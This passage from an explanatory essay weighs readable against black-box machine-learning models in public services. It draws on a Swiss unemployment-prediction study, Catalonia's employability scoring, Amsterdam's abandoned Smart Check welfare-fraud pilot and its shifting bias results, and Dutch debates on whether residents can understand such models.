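Räz tested Rudin's claim about accuracy on Swiss records of about a million jobseeker cases from 2014 to 2019. He trained each model on one year's cases and used it to predict the next year's outcomes. About a fifth of jobseekers became long-term unemployed, meaning they received benefits in each of their first 12 months without work.

Räz measured accuracy by how often a model ranked someone who became long-term unemployed above someone who didn't. Guessing would give 50%, and these models scored roughly 70% to 80%.

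| Model | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Black box | Consistently the best |
| Gradient boosting | Black box | Near the top until 2019, then dropped |
| Random forest | Black box | Surprisingly weak |
| Explainable boosting machine | Readable | Slightly behind the best black box |
| Logistic regression | Readable | Last until 2019, then ahead of two black boxes |

Räz concludes that Rudin isn't entirely right, because the best black box was more accurate than the best readable model. But the gap was small, and an agency that chose a random forest for its accuracy would have done better with the explainable boosting machine. The rankings also changed in 2019, which is another reason not to make too much of small differences. Räz doesn't know why logistic regression improved.

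The full model had 57 factors, which is a lot to read. Removing the 12 least important ones reduced accuracy only slightly. Cutting the model to 30 or 15 factors lowered it further, although a version with five factors still scored nearly 74% in one year's test. The 30-factor version also included 15 pairs of factors, so a reader would have to study 45 graphs.

Some of the curves contained errors that a SHAP chart for one person would have hidden. The income curve had sharp drops and spikes, which an expert judged to be artefacts. A jobseeker whose income fell on a spike would get a higher risk score than people earning slightly more or less. That person's SHAP chart would show the size of the effect, but not how it differed from the effect at nearby incomes. Smoothing the curves removed these artefacts with a fairly modest loss of accuracy.

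A correct curve can still mislead people about causes. The smoothed curve rises for incomes above 6,000 francs, and Räz imagines a caseworker advising jobseekers in that range to lower their income expectations. The curve can't show whether doing so would help them find work sooner.

Räz also found that false alarms were more common among older jobseekers when the threshold was set to catch 80% of the people who became long-term unemployed. Setting a separate threshold for each of three age groups made false alarms much more even across the groups, but the tool then caught only 66%. Separate thresholds also work with a black box. They make the curves less informative on their own, since two people with the same score can get different results if they are in different age groups.

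The public employment service in Catalonia already uses readable rules, but they don't predict very well. *From rules to forests* (Junquera and Kern, 2025) describes the system, which gives each jobseeker an employability score from 0 to 139 by adding up points. A separate decision tree sorts people into 15 groups, which determine the first help they receive. The weights come from human intuition, not statistics. An earlier evaluation found that 45% of caseworkers thought the system's effectiveness was low or moderate, and that caseworkers changed the assigned group in 20% of cases.

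Junquera and Kern trained machine-learning models on the service's records and found that the models were better at separating people who became long-term unemployed from those who didn't. Calibration improved even more. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk do become long-term unemployed. Calibration matters when a counsellor tells somebody their score, because a misleading number could discourage them or make them complacent.

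The existing rules ignored past unemployment, which the new models included, and nobody had designed the points to predict long-term unemployment. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the agency needs a black-box model. The agency might recover much of the gain by adding past unemployment to its points table and learning the weights from data.

### Amsterdam's readable welfare check

Amsterdam tried a readable model on real welfare applications. Its Smart Check tool was an explainable boosting machine that scored each application and marked those above 0.56 for investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Investigators can ask for an applicant's bank statements and visit their home, even if the tool marked the application by mistake.

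Amsterdam's welfare model had 15 factors, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to use fewer factors and to exclude age. The council still opposed the project, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

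The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
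| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, a choice it could not have read from any curve.

To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training, for instance by giving less weight to cases in which applicants with a non-Western nationality had been worth investigating. The gap almost disappeared. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing cases.

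Neither claim held up in the 2023 pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications. The bias reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The tool also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding applications with problems. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, having spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

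With so few applications, some of the reversal could be chance. But readability couldn't have solved the tool's main problems. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the threshold was probably too low for live use. The labels also depended on subjective judgements. A reader couldn't learn either fact from the curve for assets. The city found the bias by counting wrongly flagged people in each group, which works just as well for a model that can't be read directly.

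A black box trained on the same cases might well have failed too, so the outcome doesn't count against readable models either. Reporters could examine Smart Check because the city gave them the model and ran tests for them, which had more to do with the city's openness than with the type of model. Stopping the pilot didn't remove bias from the process, because Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, and the city's own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

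### Whether people can read a readable model

A readable model may still be too complicated for the people it scores to understand. In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) compare Amsterdam's model with the XGBoost model that Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for review. They accept that Amsterdam's model was easier to explain because it added up a separate score for each factor. But they call it partly a black box because complex statistics produced those scores, and they doubt that a resident could understand it well enough to challenge a decision.

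This objection is only partly right. A resident can see how much a curve added to their score without knowing how the software learnt it, but they would need to know more to argue that the curve was wrong.

An advisory committee on the Rotterdam case set a stricter standard in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023). The committee recommends simpler methods, such as logistic regression, and wants an agency to be able to tell people that it selected them because their age is in a certain range and they have a certain living arrangement. They could then check and dispute those facts. But logistic regression doesn't naturally produce such an explanation, because it adds up weights and no single combination of facts decides the result. A short set of rules would fit the committee's standard better.

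The number of factors can matter more than the type of model. Colorado's child-welfare model was linear, but factors that seemed to move the risk score in the wrong direction still confused screeners. Rudin cites the idea that people can handle only about seven things at once, and by that standard a linear model with 461 factors is too large to read in practice.

The evidence that readable models are easier to understand is mixed. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell and colleagues compared models for two public-policy problems and found that people could understand black boxes about as well as interpretable models. They suggest that extra information about a model may confuse people. In the experiments described earlier, Kaur and colleagues' data scientists did better with a readable model than with SHAP, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' volunteers caught fewer large mistakes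 when they could see how a model worked. Räz didn't test the Swiss model on jobseekers or caseworkers, and there seems to be no published experiment comparing whether a readable model or a black box with SHAP helps caseworkers more.
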